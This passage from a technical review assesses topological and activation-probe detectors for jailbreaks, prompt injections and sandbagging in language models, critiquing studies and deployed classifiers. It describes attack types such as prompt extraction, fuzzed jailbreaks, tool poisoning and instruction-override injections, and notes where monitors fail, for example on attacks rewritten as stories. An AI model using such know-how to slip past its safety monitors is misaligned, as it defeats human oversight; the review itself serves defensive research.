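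Kostenok and colleagues give unfamiliar inputs as one reason to want such a score, but their test data came from the same sources as their training data. The experiment supports using topology to find BERT's mistakes on familiar text. To learn whether it also works on unfamiliar text, they could have trained on the English grammar sentences and tested on sentences from another source.

### Larger and causal models

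No published test since 2024 appears to use attention topology to detect out-of-distribution text in a causal model, or in any model much larger than BERT. Pollano and colleagues argue that their method should in theory apply to any transformer with several attention heads, but H3 features would take a lot of computation for long prompts.

The closest recent work doesn't address this question. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) studies unfamiliar inputs using the topology of a network's internal vectors, not its attention maps. The hallucination detector of Bazarova and colleagues uses attention maps from larger causal models, but it checks a model's answers, not its inputs.

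Their results give some reason to doubt that the same features would detect both hallucinations and out-of-distribution text. A few heads separated supported from unsupported answers on every dataset they examined, and heads chosen on one set of news summaries worked about equally well on another. That consistency is useful for detecting hallucinations, but an out-of-distribution detector needs features that change when the source of the text changes, so it would probably have to rely on different heads.

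## Can the topology reveal jailbreaks, injected instructions and adversarial prefixes?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested a detector based on the persistent homology of attention maps on a standard jailbreak benchmark. The topological methods that run on models with billions of parameters, such as *HalluZig*, detect hallucinations. The closest direct evidence is in *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which put two kinds of prefix in front of harmless prompts and measured how the persistence diagrams changed. It used small models and compared groups of prompts, without building a detector. Researchers have built jailbreak detectors from graphs of tokens, and some score highly, but none of these uses persistent homology.

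### Loops in prompts with an added prefix

Tsai and colleagues' first kind of prefix, "sandbagging", is meant to make a model perform worse than it can. They took these prefixes from a public list and put them in front of Yelp reviews to make 50 pairs of prompts, each pair having one prompt with a prefix and one without. The second kind, "code injection", is worded as a system command or an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. They used 20 pairs of this kind, based on descriptions of short programming tasks.

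The models included BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA, CodeBERT (a version trained on code), and DistilGPT2 (a compressed GPT-2 with causal attention maps). RoBERTa and CodeBERT each have about 125 million parameters.

The pipeline differs from the usual one in two respects. Tsai and colleagues average the heads of a layer into one map, and they rescale that map so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If Ã is the rescaled map, then

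distance(i, j) = 1 − (Ãᵢⱼ + Ãⱼᵢ) / 2

With the sandbagging prefix, loops tended to be shorter-lived. In BERT's sixth layer, they concentrated at births of 0.008 to 0.012 and deaths of 0.012 to 0.016, close to the diagonal of the persistence diagram, while reviews without a prefix had more long-lived loops. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift. The Betti curve for loops also peaked earlier and higher with the prefix. Code injection pushed the loops into a narrower region of the diagram, though not always towards the diagonal.

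Tsai and colleagues describe both changes as "topological compression", a term they take from Fay and colleagues' work on hidden activations. The term fits the higher Betti peak less well, because a higher peak means that more loops exist at the same time. The prefix therefore seems to have increased the number of loops while shortening their lifetimes. Tsai and colleagues also describe the CodeBERT results inconsistently, with the injected prompts' loops spanning nearly the whole diagram in one passage and forming a tight cluster in another.

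### The size of the differences

To put numbers on the change, Tsai and colleagues used the bottleneck distance. It pairs each dot in one persistence diagram with a dot in the other, or with the nearest point on the diagonal, and chooses the pairing that makes the longest move as short as possible. The length of that move is the distance. These are the averages for loops, with the spread after the ± sign:

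| | Sandbagging prefix | Code injection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0035 ± 0.0009 | 0.0048 ± 0.0012 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0052 ± 0.0011 | 0.0061 ± 0.0014 |
| CodeBERT | not given | 0.0092 ± 0.0018 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.0021 ± 0.0008 | not given |

(The caption of the original table says to multiply by 10⁻³, but the text quotes the same figures without doing so, which fits the reported births and deaths better.)

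These distances compare each prompt with its own altered version. There is no comparable distance for two clean prompts, so we can't tell whether 0.005 is large. Two ordinary reviews of different lengths might well be further apart. As in the word-substitution experiments, the measure also needs a clean version of each prompt, which an operator wouldn't have.

The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Any dot can move to the diagonal, a distance of half its lifetime, so the bottleneck distance can't exceed half the longest lifetime in the two diagrams. A model with longer-lived loops can therefore have larger distances, regardless of the prefix's effect. Tsai and colleagues instead attribute RoBERTa's larger distances to its capacity and suggest that CodeBERT is especially vulnerable to code injection. But CodeBERT turns text into vectors and doesn't carry out instructions,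 so a change in its attention maps is weak evidence of whether an injection would succeed.

They also conclude that code injection is more disruptive than sandbagging, but the length of the underlying texts may explain this difference. A programming task in their dataset is usually a single sentence, so a ten-token prefix might lengthen it by half, while it would lengthen a 200-token review by 5%.

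For code injection in CodeBERT, the model with the clearest separation, Tsai and colleagues report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.124 between the distributions of loops in clean and injected prompts. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 or about 0.69, depending on the units, for distributions that don't overlap. At 0.124, a classifier given a single loop could tell which kind of prompt it came from at most about 74% of the time. A detector that combined a prompt's many loops might do better, but only if the loops in each prompt shift the same way as the loops overall.

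With so few prompts, even a perfect detection result would have been inconclusive. A detector that raised no false alarms on 20 clean prompts could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 50 clean prompts, the limit is about 6%.

Tsai and colleagues add a case study of how RoBERTa's topological features relate to the text's linguistic features. For 816 pairs of one linguistic and one topological feature, they compared the correlation's p-value with and without the sandbagging prefix. The p-value didn't change for 639 pairs and changed by more than 0.1 for only 14. P-values vary a lot between samples of 50, so a few large changes are unsurprising. Several of the 14 also involve readability or sentence length, which an extra line of text alters directly.

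### Are the sandbagging prefixes an attack?

Tsai and colleagues define a sandbagging prefix as a sequence of tokens that an attacker has optimised to degrade the model's output, but the prefixes they used don't look optimised. They are greetings and status lines of 15 to 95 characters, typically ones like "Operation mode: normal" and "Ready to assist with your next query!" The list is part of a Hugging Face collection titled *Sandbagging research sprint 1*.

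A similar dataset from the Hugging Face user jbloom-aisi suggests that such lines are cues for a model that researchers have trained to underperform in some settings and not in others. Each question in that dataset has a prefix and a true-or-false field called "sandbagging_environment". BERT and the other models in the experiment had no such training, so there is no reason to expect a status line to make them perform worse. Tsai and colleagues don't show that it did, and they label the example outputs in their paper as illustrative.

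The experiment probably shows how attention changes when someone adds a short, unrelated line to a restaurant review. The topology reflects that change, but a detector that relied on it would flag a user who opens with a friendly greeting.

The sandbagging comparison doesn't control for length either. The altered prompt is the baseline plus an extra line, so it is always longer, and topological features vary with length. A better baseline would be the same review with a different line of equal length in front.

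The injection comparison may be better matched. The appendix describes it the same way, as a task with a prefix against a task without one, but the main text calls the baseline "safe code", which suggests that the clean prompts also contained code. If they did, length or the presence of code is less likely to explain the difference. Unusual vocabulary and punctuation could still explain it, since the injected fragments include database commands and web scripts.

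### Loops that appear too early

The reported births near 0.01 are hard to reconcile with the distance formula. A loop needs a ring of at least four tokens, and it appears only once every link in the ring has been added. A birth at 0.01 therefore requires every link to have an average rescaled weight of at least 0.99, which means both of its weights must be at least 0.98. Each token in the ring would have to give both of its neighbours nearly the largest weight in the map. Since each row sums to 1, that largest weight could be no more than about 0.51.

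One such ring would be a coincidence. But attention maps usually have a few strong weights and many weak ones, and much of the strong attention goes in one direction, towards a sink, so loops from 50 different prompts would be very unlikely to cluster at this value by chance.

For DistilGPT2, the formula rules out such early births. Its causal maps already contain weights of 0 and 1, so rescaling doesn't change them. One of the two weights in each pair is 0, so their average is at most 0.5 and every distance is at least 0.5.

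Births near 0.01 would make sense if the computation had used the attention weights as distances, without subtracting them from 1. When each of 100 tokens spreads its attention equally over all 100, every weight is 0.01. But the weakest links would then be added first, and a short-lived loop would represent tokens that pay little attention to each other. This explanation is a guess that can't be checked from the paper alone. Tsai and colleagues say that their code is available but give no link. The obvious place to check is the code repository named in the abstract of a study of word substitutions by Tang and colleagues, who are largely the same team.

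The answer also determines how much of the result could be explained by length. Suppose a 12-token prefix lengthens a text from 100 tokens to 112. If attention is spread equally, the average weight falls from 0.0100 to 0.0089. If weights serve as distances, the birth and death values of loops both fall by about 11%, so loops appear earlier and persist for less time, as Tsai and colleagues report for sandbagging. If the published formula is right, weaker weights mean longer distances, so extra length should delay the loops. Length could then explain why the Betti peak is higher, because more tokens can form more loops, but not why it comes earlier.

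### What jailbreaks change in larger models

Work on instruction-tuned models gives a better idea of what a real jailbreak does to attention, though it doesn't use persistent homology. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) averages the attention maps of three such models over many benign prompts and over many jailbreak prompts, then subtracts one average from the other. The differences are consistent but confined to small parts of the map, and the study describes them as targeted rerouting of attention rather than disruption of the whole map.

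Features that summarise a whole graph can easily miss local changes. If a jailbreak changes ten links by 0.1 each, the total length of the spanning tree can change by at most 1. Adding two ordinary tokens, each with a strongest link of 0.3, typically adds about 1.4 to the tree. Ordinary differences in prompt length could therefore hide the jailbreak's effect on this feature. Features that record individual bars might detect the change more reliably, and so might a detector that uses only part of the graph.

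The differences may also cancel out between heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examines the activations of individual heads, meaning their outputs and not their attention maps, in the early layers of two Llama models. Benign prompts produced fairly uniform activations, and openly harmful ones produced strong contrasts between heads. Jailbreaks pushed some heads strongly up and others strongly down:

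| | Heads examined | Respond to harm and stay stable under attack | Pushed down by attacks | Pushed up by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

Fewer than one head in ten shifted under attack, and about as many moved in one direction as in the other. If attention maps behave similarly, averaging the heads before computing a diagram could erase much of the evidence. Suppose a link has a weight of 0.2 in two heads, and a jailbreak raises it to 0.35 in one and lowers it to 0.05 in the other, so the average is still 0.2. Tsai and colleagues and *HalluZig* both average the heads of a layer, whereas the older BERT detectors compute a separate diagram for every head.

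Selecting a few informative heads would avoid the problem, but the selected heads may not work on new data. Hung and colleagues' injection detector chooses its heads once, using synthetic data. It worked well on other datasets in its original evaluation but mostly failed in Kawasaki and Lee's tests on agents.

The prompt-to-answer method that Voronkova and colleagues use on code could be adapted to detect injected instructions. An agent's operator usually knows which tokens are the user's instruction and which come from a web page or tool, so the method could measure how well the outside material, or the start of the model's reply, connects to the user's instruction. An injection that draws attention away from the instruction should weaken that connection, even if the overall pattern of links stays the same.

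Nobody appears to have tried this, and it might not beat a simpler score. If the only token outside the instruction is the last one in the prompt, the length of its component bar is 1 minus its strongest attention weight to the instruction, which is nearly what Hung and colleagues already measure. Topology could add something only through indirect links, where one token connects to the instruction through another.

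### Jailbreak detectors that use graphs without homology

*GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest reported results among detectors that use a graph built from a model's own internals. It builds a token–layer graph, which represents how information about each token moves through the model's layers. It then decides whether the prompt is a jailbreak from structural features of the graph at several scales and semantic features that reflect what the prompt is about. The most similar topological method is *HalluZig*, which also follows the attention graph from layer to layer.

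| | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that still succeed | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Benign prompts refused | 7.1% | 6.8% |

An attack success rate can be lower than the share of attacks that a detector misses, because the model refuses some jailbreaks without any help. If half of the jailbreaks would have worked on an undefended LLaMA-2, a success rate of 1.9% means that the detector missed about 4% of those. If only a tenth would have worked, it missed 19%. The refusal rate may also include benign prompts that the model would have refused without the detector.

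Refusing about 7% of benign prompts would be a problem in ordinary use. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, LLaMA-2 would refuse about 71 benign prompts for every jailbreak it received. LLaMA-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so the figures don't show how the method would work on current models.

GraphShield is the best evidence so far that the way information moves through a model can help expose a jailbreak. It doesn't show that loops and components would help, because its scores combine structural and semantic features, and the semantic features supply the information that a persistence diagram leaves out.

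Forough, Maheri and Haddadi (2025), in *GuardNet*, take a different approach and never look inside the model they protect. They run the prompt through Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, and keep its weights fixed. The filter works as follows:

1. Longformer produces a vector for each token and one attention map, averaged over the heads of its last layer.
2. The filter builds a graph with the tokens as points. It links each token to its neighbours in the text, to the 32 tokens it attends to most, and to the words it depends on grammatically.
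3. A graph neural network updates each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens linked to it, and does this twice.
4. The filter averages the updated vectors and converts the result into a probability that the prompt is an attack.
5. If the probability is above a threshold, a second network scores each token, replaces the suspicious ones with a blank marker, and passes the rest of the prompt on.

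The tests used two types of attack. PLeak is designed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. LLM-Fuzzer starts from 77 handwritten jailbreak templates, alters them at random and keeps the versions that work. Forough and colleagues compared their filter with TextDefense, which measures how unevenly a prediction depends on individual words.

| Whole prompts (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, TextDefense |
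|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 90.3 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 72.1 |
| PLeak, film reviews | 97.9 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 66.4 |

These scores are very high, but the false alarm rate differs between datasets. On financial news, the filter classified 94.4% of prompts correctly and caught every attack, so all its errors were false alarms. About half of the prompts must have been benign to give these figures, so the filter flagged roughly 12% of benign prompts. The same calculation gives about 2% for film reviews.

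Finding the harmful part of a prompt was harder. On LLM-Fuzzer, the second network caught 90.8% of the adversarial tokens, but its precision was 63.5%, so more than a third of the tokens it blanked out were harmless. Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because Forough and colleagues counted every token that differed from the original prompt as adversarial, even if the change had no effect.

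The LLM-Fuzzer result may also depend on the data split, which used five parts and trained on four at a time. With only 77 starting templates, variants of the same template will end up in both the training and test data unless they are deliberately kept together, and no such step appears in the description of the procedure. The filter could then recognise familiar templates without learning anything general about jailbreaks.

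In later tests the same filter did less well on this attack. Forough, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in an updated presentation of *GuardNet*, give an F1 score of 90.0% on LLM-Fuzzer, down from 99.8%, without explaining the change. They also report results on JailbreakBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests and harmless counterparts:

| F1 on whole prompts (%) | JailbreakBench | LLM-Fuzzer |
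|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, retrained as a classifier | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| BERT, retrained as a classifier | 89.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 77.0 | not given |
| TextDefense | 69.7 | 66.3 |

An ordinary text classifier therefore comes within about five points of GuardNet on JailbreakBench without using a graph. The rest of GuardNet's lead could come from the attention links, the grammatical links, the graph network or Longformer's vectors.

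For short prompts, the attention links can't be the reason. In a prompt of 32 tokens or fewer, each token's list of its 32 strongest links includes every token in the prompt, so the attention part of the graph is the same for any two prompts of equal length. Many of the financial news items and film reviews are single sentences of about this size. An attack that makes such a text much longer would produce a sparser graph, which the network could use as a sign of length.

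We also can't use GuardNet's attention to test whether jailbreaks disturb attention, because it comes from Longformer, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. Longformer therefore can't show the drop in attention to forbidden words that *Attention Slipping* reports. The filter recognises how attack prompts are written. A topological detector that ran on a separate encoder like this would need less compute than one that used the protected model's own maps, but it couldn't detect a jailbreak's effect on the protected model's attention either.

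*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tests how much a graph helps to detect attacks in the requests that AI agents send to software tools. It represents the content of each request as a vector and compares graph networks with classifiers that receive the same kind of vectors but no graph. A simple neural network without a graph nearly matched the best graph network, and in the main test, classifiers made of many decision trees did better than every neural network. The paper concludes that most of the signal was in the content. Its graphs connect tool requests rather than tokens, so the finding may not apply to attention maps, but it shows why a graph-based detector's high score isn't enough to show that the graph helps.

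The same study describes MindGuard, which detects tool poisoning, a form of indirect injection in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool that an agent uses. MindGuard uses attention weights to build a graph of what each of the model's decisions depends on. Its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, was between 94% and 99%. So attention graphs can expose injected instructions in at least one setting. But MindGuard's graph keeps track of what each point stands for, unlike a persistence diagram.

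### The shape of a persuasive prompt

Some jailbreaks use persuasion, surrounding a forbidden request with appeals to authority, emotional language or a gradual argument, and read like normal prose. *Beyond Mere Token Analysis* (Kaul, Saibewar and Babar, 2025) argues that these prompts have a recognisable shape because they keep returning to earlier points. Its method uses token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, rather than attention maps.

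The method turns each prompt into a hypergraph, in which a single link can join any number of tokens. A window slides along the text, and the tokens inside it at each position form a forward link. Forward links record the order of the text. The method then draws a ball of fixed radius around each token's vector and joins all the tokens whose vectors fall inside it with a back link. Back links connect words with similar meanings, however far apart they are in the text. The distance between two tokens is the smallest number of links needed to get from one to the other, and a setting controls how many tokens consecutive links must share.

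With six tokens and a three-token window that moves two tokens at a time, the forward links are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6}. Links connect if they share at least one token, so tokens 1 and 6 are three links apart. If token 6 repeats the idea of token 1, a back link {1, 6} puts them one link apart and closes a cycle. Kaul and colleagues say that malicious prompts typically contain more of these cycles, while benign prompts look more like trees.

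To compare two prompts, the method needs a distance between hypergraphs of different sizes. Kaul and colleagues use a version of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Let φ be a way of assigning each token of prompt X to a token of prompt Y. Its distortion is the largest amount by which it changes the distance between two tokens:

dis(φ) = max | d(x, x′) − d(φ(x), φ(x′)) |

The method looks for the assignment from X to Y with the least distortion, does the same from Y to X, and takes half of the larger distortion. Finding the exact value could take far too long, so the method uses estimates, whose computing time grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of tokens. A support vector machine, which classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training examples, then labels the prompt as harmful or benign.

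Kaul and colleagues report that their filter clearly beats general-purpose defences on persuasion attacks and roughly matches specialised defences on attacks generated by an algorithm. The claim about cycles comes closest in this literature to a prediction about loops, and it suggests looking for long-lived H1 features in persuasive prompts, particularly in heads that attend to earlier mentions of the same idea.

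Length may be a confounder here too. The distortion between two prompts is at least the difference between their longest internal distances. If the window moves two tokens at a time and there are no back links, a 200-token prompt is about 100 links from end to end and a 50-token prompt is about 25, so the distance between the two prompts is at least 37, regardless of content. Back links reduce this effect by creating shortcuts. But if the malicious prompts in a test are longer than the benign ones, the filter can still use the difference in length.

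Good results with this distance also don't guarantee good results with persistence diagrams computed from the same hypergraphs. By a standard theorem, the bottleneck distance between the diagrams of two spaces is at most twice their Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Prompts with similar shapes must therefore have similar diagrams, but prompts with different shapes can have similar diagrams too. For example, six tokens in a chain and six in a star, with every link of length 1, both give five component bars of length 1 and no loops, so their diagrams are identical. However, the ends of the chain are five links apart, while no two tokens in the star are more than two apart. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the chain and the star is therefore at least 1.5, so the filter could tell them apart.

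## How do topological detectors compare with activation probes?

Topological detection of jailbreaks is almost untested, but AI companies already screen live conversations with activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. To be useful, a topological detector would have to outperform these probes or catch attacks that they miss.

### How a probe works

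A transformer's hidden activations are the vectors that its layers produce for each token, usually with several thousand numbers in each. A linear probe is a logistic regression on the vector x from a chosen layer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

For example, if the vector is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b is −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. The probe can convert this score to a probability, here 0.73, and it raises an alarm if the probability is above a threshold. A developer fits the weights to labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, without changing the model itself.

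Many topological detectors also end with a logistic regression, so they differ from probes mainly in their input. The developer of a probe has to choose whether to use only the last token's vector, average the scores of all the tokens, or look for the highest-scoring passage.

### What each method can see

A topological detector uses only the attention map, which records where each token gets its information. An activation probe uses vectors that also carry the information itself. For example, "How do I poison a rat?" and "How do I poison a guest?" have the same grammar and may produce similar attention links in many heads, but "rat" and "guest" have different vectors. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* also distinguishes the routing shown by attention from the content shown by hidden activations.

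A layer's attention map contains no information beyond the activation vectors entering that layer and the tokens' positions, because the model computes the queries and keys from those vectors. But a linear probe can't reconstruct the map, because attention scores come from multiplying pairs of vectors and the probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a single vector. Topological features of the map could therefore reveal relations between tokens that a linear probe misses.

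*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also provides evidence that activations still indicate harmful content after a jailbreak has worked. Attacks suppress some attention heads, and intervening on only eight of these raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 0% to over 95%. Other heads keep responding to harmful content, and a detector that read them performed competitively without any training. A probe could use the same signal.

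### A research detector for jailbreak prompts

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* also tests a detector based on activations. For each layer, it stacks the vectors of all the prompts into a three-dimensional block and approximates the block with 20 simple patterns:

X(n, t, j) ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(n) · bᵣ(t) · cᵣ(j)

Here n is the prompt, t the token's position and j the position within the vector. The 20 values of aᵣ(n) summarise prompt n, and a small classifier uses them to label it as benign or a jailbreak. The classifier had consistently high F1 scores on eight models, including one that isn't a transformer. Benign and jailbreak prompts were already separable in early layers.

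The method worked on the outputs of both attention heads and whole layers. This doesn't show that attention maps alone would be enough, because the heads' outputs also include the value vectors.

In a second experiment, the classifier chose which parts of a Llama-3.1-8B model to skip as the model processed each prompt. The model's safety training had been disabled. Skipping whole layers that the classifier found suspicious stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted six of 100 benign prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted eight benign prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis, who ran the study, conclude that whole layers capture more of the computation behind a jailbreak than attention does. But skipping a whole layer also removes more of the model, and they counted incoherent or truncated replies to jailbreaks as successful defences.

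The detection scores may partly reflect prompt length. Prompts of different lengths need padding to fit into one block, so the patterns can depend on where each prompt ends, and the study doesn't control for this. Its prompts are also mostly handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-play and instructions never to refuse, and include no attacks optimised by an algorithm.

### Probes in deployed systems

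*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. The table compares a linear probe that averages over tokens, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts.

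| Error rate (%) | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Benign security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

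Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few in the attack. If ten consecutive tokens score 8 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.91 and the prompt looks safe. The selected probe passes each vector through a small neural network, computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest result, which would be 8 in this example.

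Topological features that summarise a whole prompt have the same weakness. Computing a persistence diagram for each window might help, but it would miss links between distant parts of the prompt.

The results also varied by type of attack, which a single overall score doesn't show. The selected probe was much better than Gemini at spotting existing jailbreaks and much worse at spotting attacks rewritten as stories. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

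Anthropic has developed probes for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, it reported that reusing a model's internal computations could greatly reduce the computation safety classifiers need, with little loss of accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a linear probe that uses activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and scores the conversation continuously while the model writes its answer.

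This makes training harder, because a harmful conversation may start harmlessly but has only one label for the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score during the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by

weight(t) = e^z(t) / Σₛ e^z(s)

where z(t) is the averaged score at that position. Positions with high scores dominate, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without much penalty. The same weighting severely penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

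The threshold was set so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A detector needs about this false-positive rate when only one input in a thousand is bad. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, close to that of a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The probe runs on Claude's answer as well as the prompt, so the 1.4% figure doesn't measure jailbreak detection from prompts alone. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even late in the answer, and note that this may make the attacks' success rate look too low. The probe covers only one group of dangerous topics, so it wouldn't flag a jailbreak aimed at something else.

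Cunningham and colleagues then ran a two-stage system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which read the text. The system combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

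The combination works partly because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. A topological detector that caught attacks the probe missed could therefore be useful even if it didn't outperform the probe overall.

Activation detectors vary in how well they work on text. *SALLIE* (2026) looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections by comparing a prompt's hidden activations with those of its nearest neighbours. Pollano and colleagues' out-of-distribution detector makes a similar comparison using topological features. In a two-dimensional projection of *SALLIE*'s activations, image attacks form fairly distinct groups, but text attacks overlap much more with benign text. The best layers also differ between models, so developers have to retune the detector for each model.

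### When an internal signal follows the wrong difference

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an internal signal can fail when the benign prompts change. The study measured how uncertain a language model is about the next token at several layers. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to words at an intermediate layer and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, calculated with the same formula as persistence entropy. It is zero when the model is certain and about 1.39 when the model divides its prediction equally among four tokens. The main detector measures how often entropy moves in one direction from one token to the next. Falling entropy counts as a sign of harm for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and rising entropy does for Gemma-7B.

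Nikolenko and colleagues compared three sets of harmful requests with ordinary benign prompts from two sources. They then replaced the benign prompts with JailbreakBench prompts that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives the average AUROC at about two-thirds of each model's depth.

| AUROC | Ordinary benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
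|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

They attribute the drop to overlap between harmful prompts and benign prompts with similar wording. But even complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5, and these scores are lower. Llama's score on StrongREJECT, one of the harmful sets, was 0.090, so the detector ranked the benign prompt as more harmful in 91% of pairs that each contained one harmful and one benign prompt. The detector still separated the two groups well but in the wrong direction, which suggests that it was responding to some property other than harm.

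Prompt length is a plausible candidate. The four JailbreakBench examples that Nikolenko and colleagues quote are all short, single-sentence requests, and the paper lists a comparison with prompt length as future work. Length could also explain a result from Llama's first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine information from different tokens. There, the highest entropy in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 on ordinary benign prompts, almost as high as the main detector's. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a very high value, though differences in vocabulary could also produce this result.

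The study provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because most of its harmful prompts are direct requests with no attempt to get around safety training, and its Llama and Gemma models are base versions that haven't been trained to refuse. Still, topological features also summarize internal activity and vary with prompt length and format, so a high AUROC against ordinary benign prompts would be weak evidence for topological detectors too.

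### Persistent homology on activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) applies persistent homology directly to activations from six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Its dataset has more than 62,000 inputs, each combining a user's request with retrieved text. In the poisoned inputs, the retrieved text contains an injected instruction.

In their main analysis, Fay and colleagues represented each prompt by one point, the vector of its last token at a given layer. They computed one persistence diagram for each cloud of 4,096 prompts, either all clean or all poisoned, rather than one for each prompt. They made 64 clouds of each type per layer, summarised each diagram with up to 41 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to distinguish clean clouds from poisoned ones. It made no errors on the test clouds for any of the six models.

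They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on single prompts. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

| Accuracy (%) | What it classifies | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | One prompt | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Support vector machine | One prompt | 88.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | One prompt | 87.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Persistent homology | 4,096 prompts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

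The perfect score on clouds in the last row doesn't show that persistent homology can identify a single attack, because classifying a large group of prompts is far easier than classifying one. Suppose some measurement is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher for poisoned prompts. For single prompts, that gives an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the averages of poisoned and clean groups almost never overlap.

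The test clouds also weren't independent of the training clouds. Filling 64 clouds of 4,096 prompts without repeats would take 262,144 prompts of each type, several times the size of the dataset, so many prompts must appear in more than one cloud. Fay and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to understand how attacks change a model, and say its accuracy should be seen as complementary to that of linear methods.

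Fay and colleagues found that poisoned prompts are more spread out. Their clouds generally have longer component bars and fewer loops, and those loops appear later and last longer. Exceptions include the number of loops in the 70-billion-parameter model, which rises in some layers and falls in others. Fay and colleagues call the pattern "topological compression", but Tsai and colleagues used that name for nearly the opposite pattern with sandbagging prefixes, where there were more loops, which appeared earlier and died sooner. The points are prompts in one study and tokens in the other, so the results don't contradict each other, but they aren't evidence of a shared signature either.

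A second analysis does produce a diagram from a single prompt. Each point represents a neuron, meaning one position in the activation vector, and its coordinates are the neuron's values in two consecutive layers. Neurons whose values barely change lie near the diagonal, and those that change a lot can form loops away from it. In Mistral-7B, poisoned prompts had less total loop lifetime than clean prompts in the early layers and more in the deeper ones, with the two diverging around layer 12. The difference disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how particular neurons change between layers.

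Loop lifetimes could be the basis of a detector for single prompts, but Fay and colleagues report averages for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, not how accurately the lifetimes classify each one. Linear classifiers had already reached at least 99.5% by layer 8 on the same kind of data, which leaves little room for improvement on this dataset.

### Tests on batches of images

*Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, the earlier study of models that match images with text, also relies on groups. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues took batches of images and compared the topology of the model's image representations with that of its text representations. One of their two measures starts from the total persistence of a set of points in dimension i:

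Persᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α

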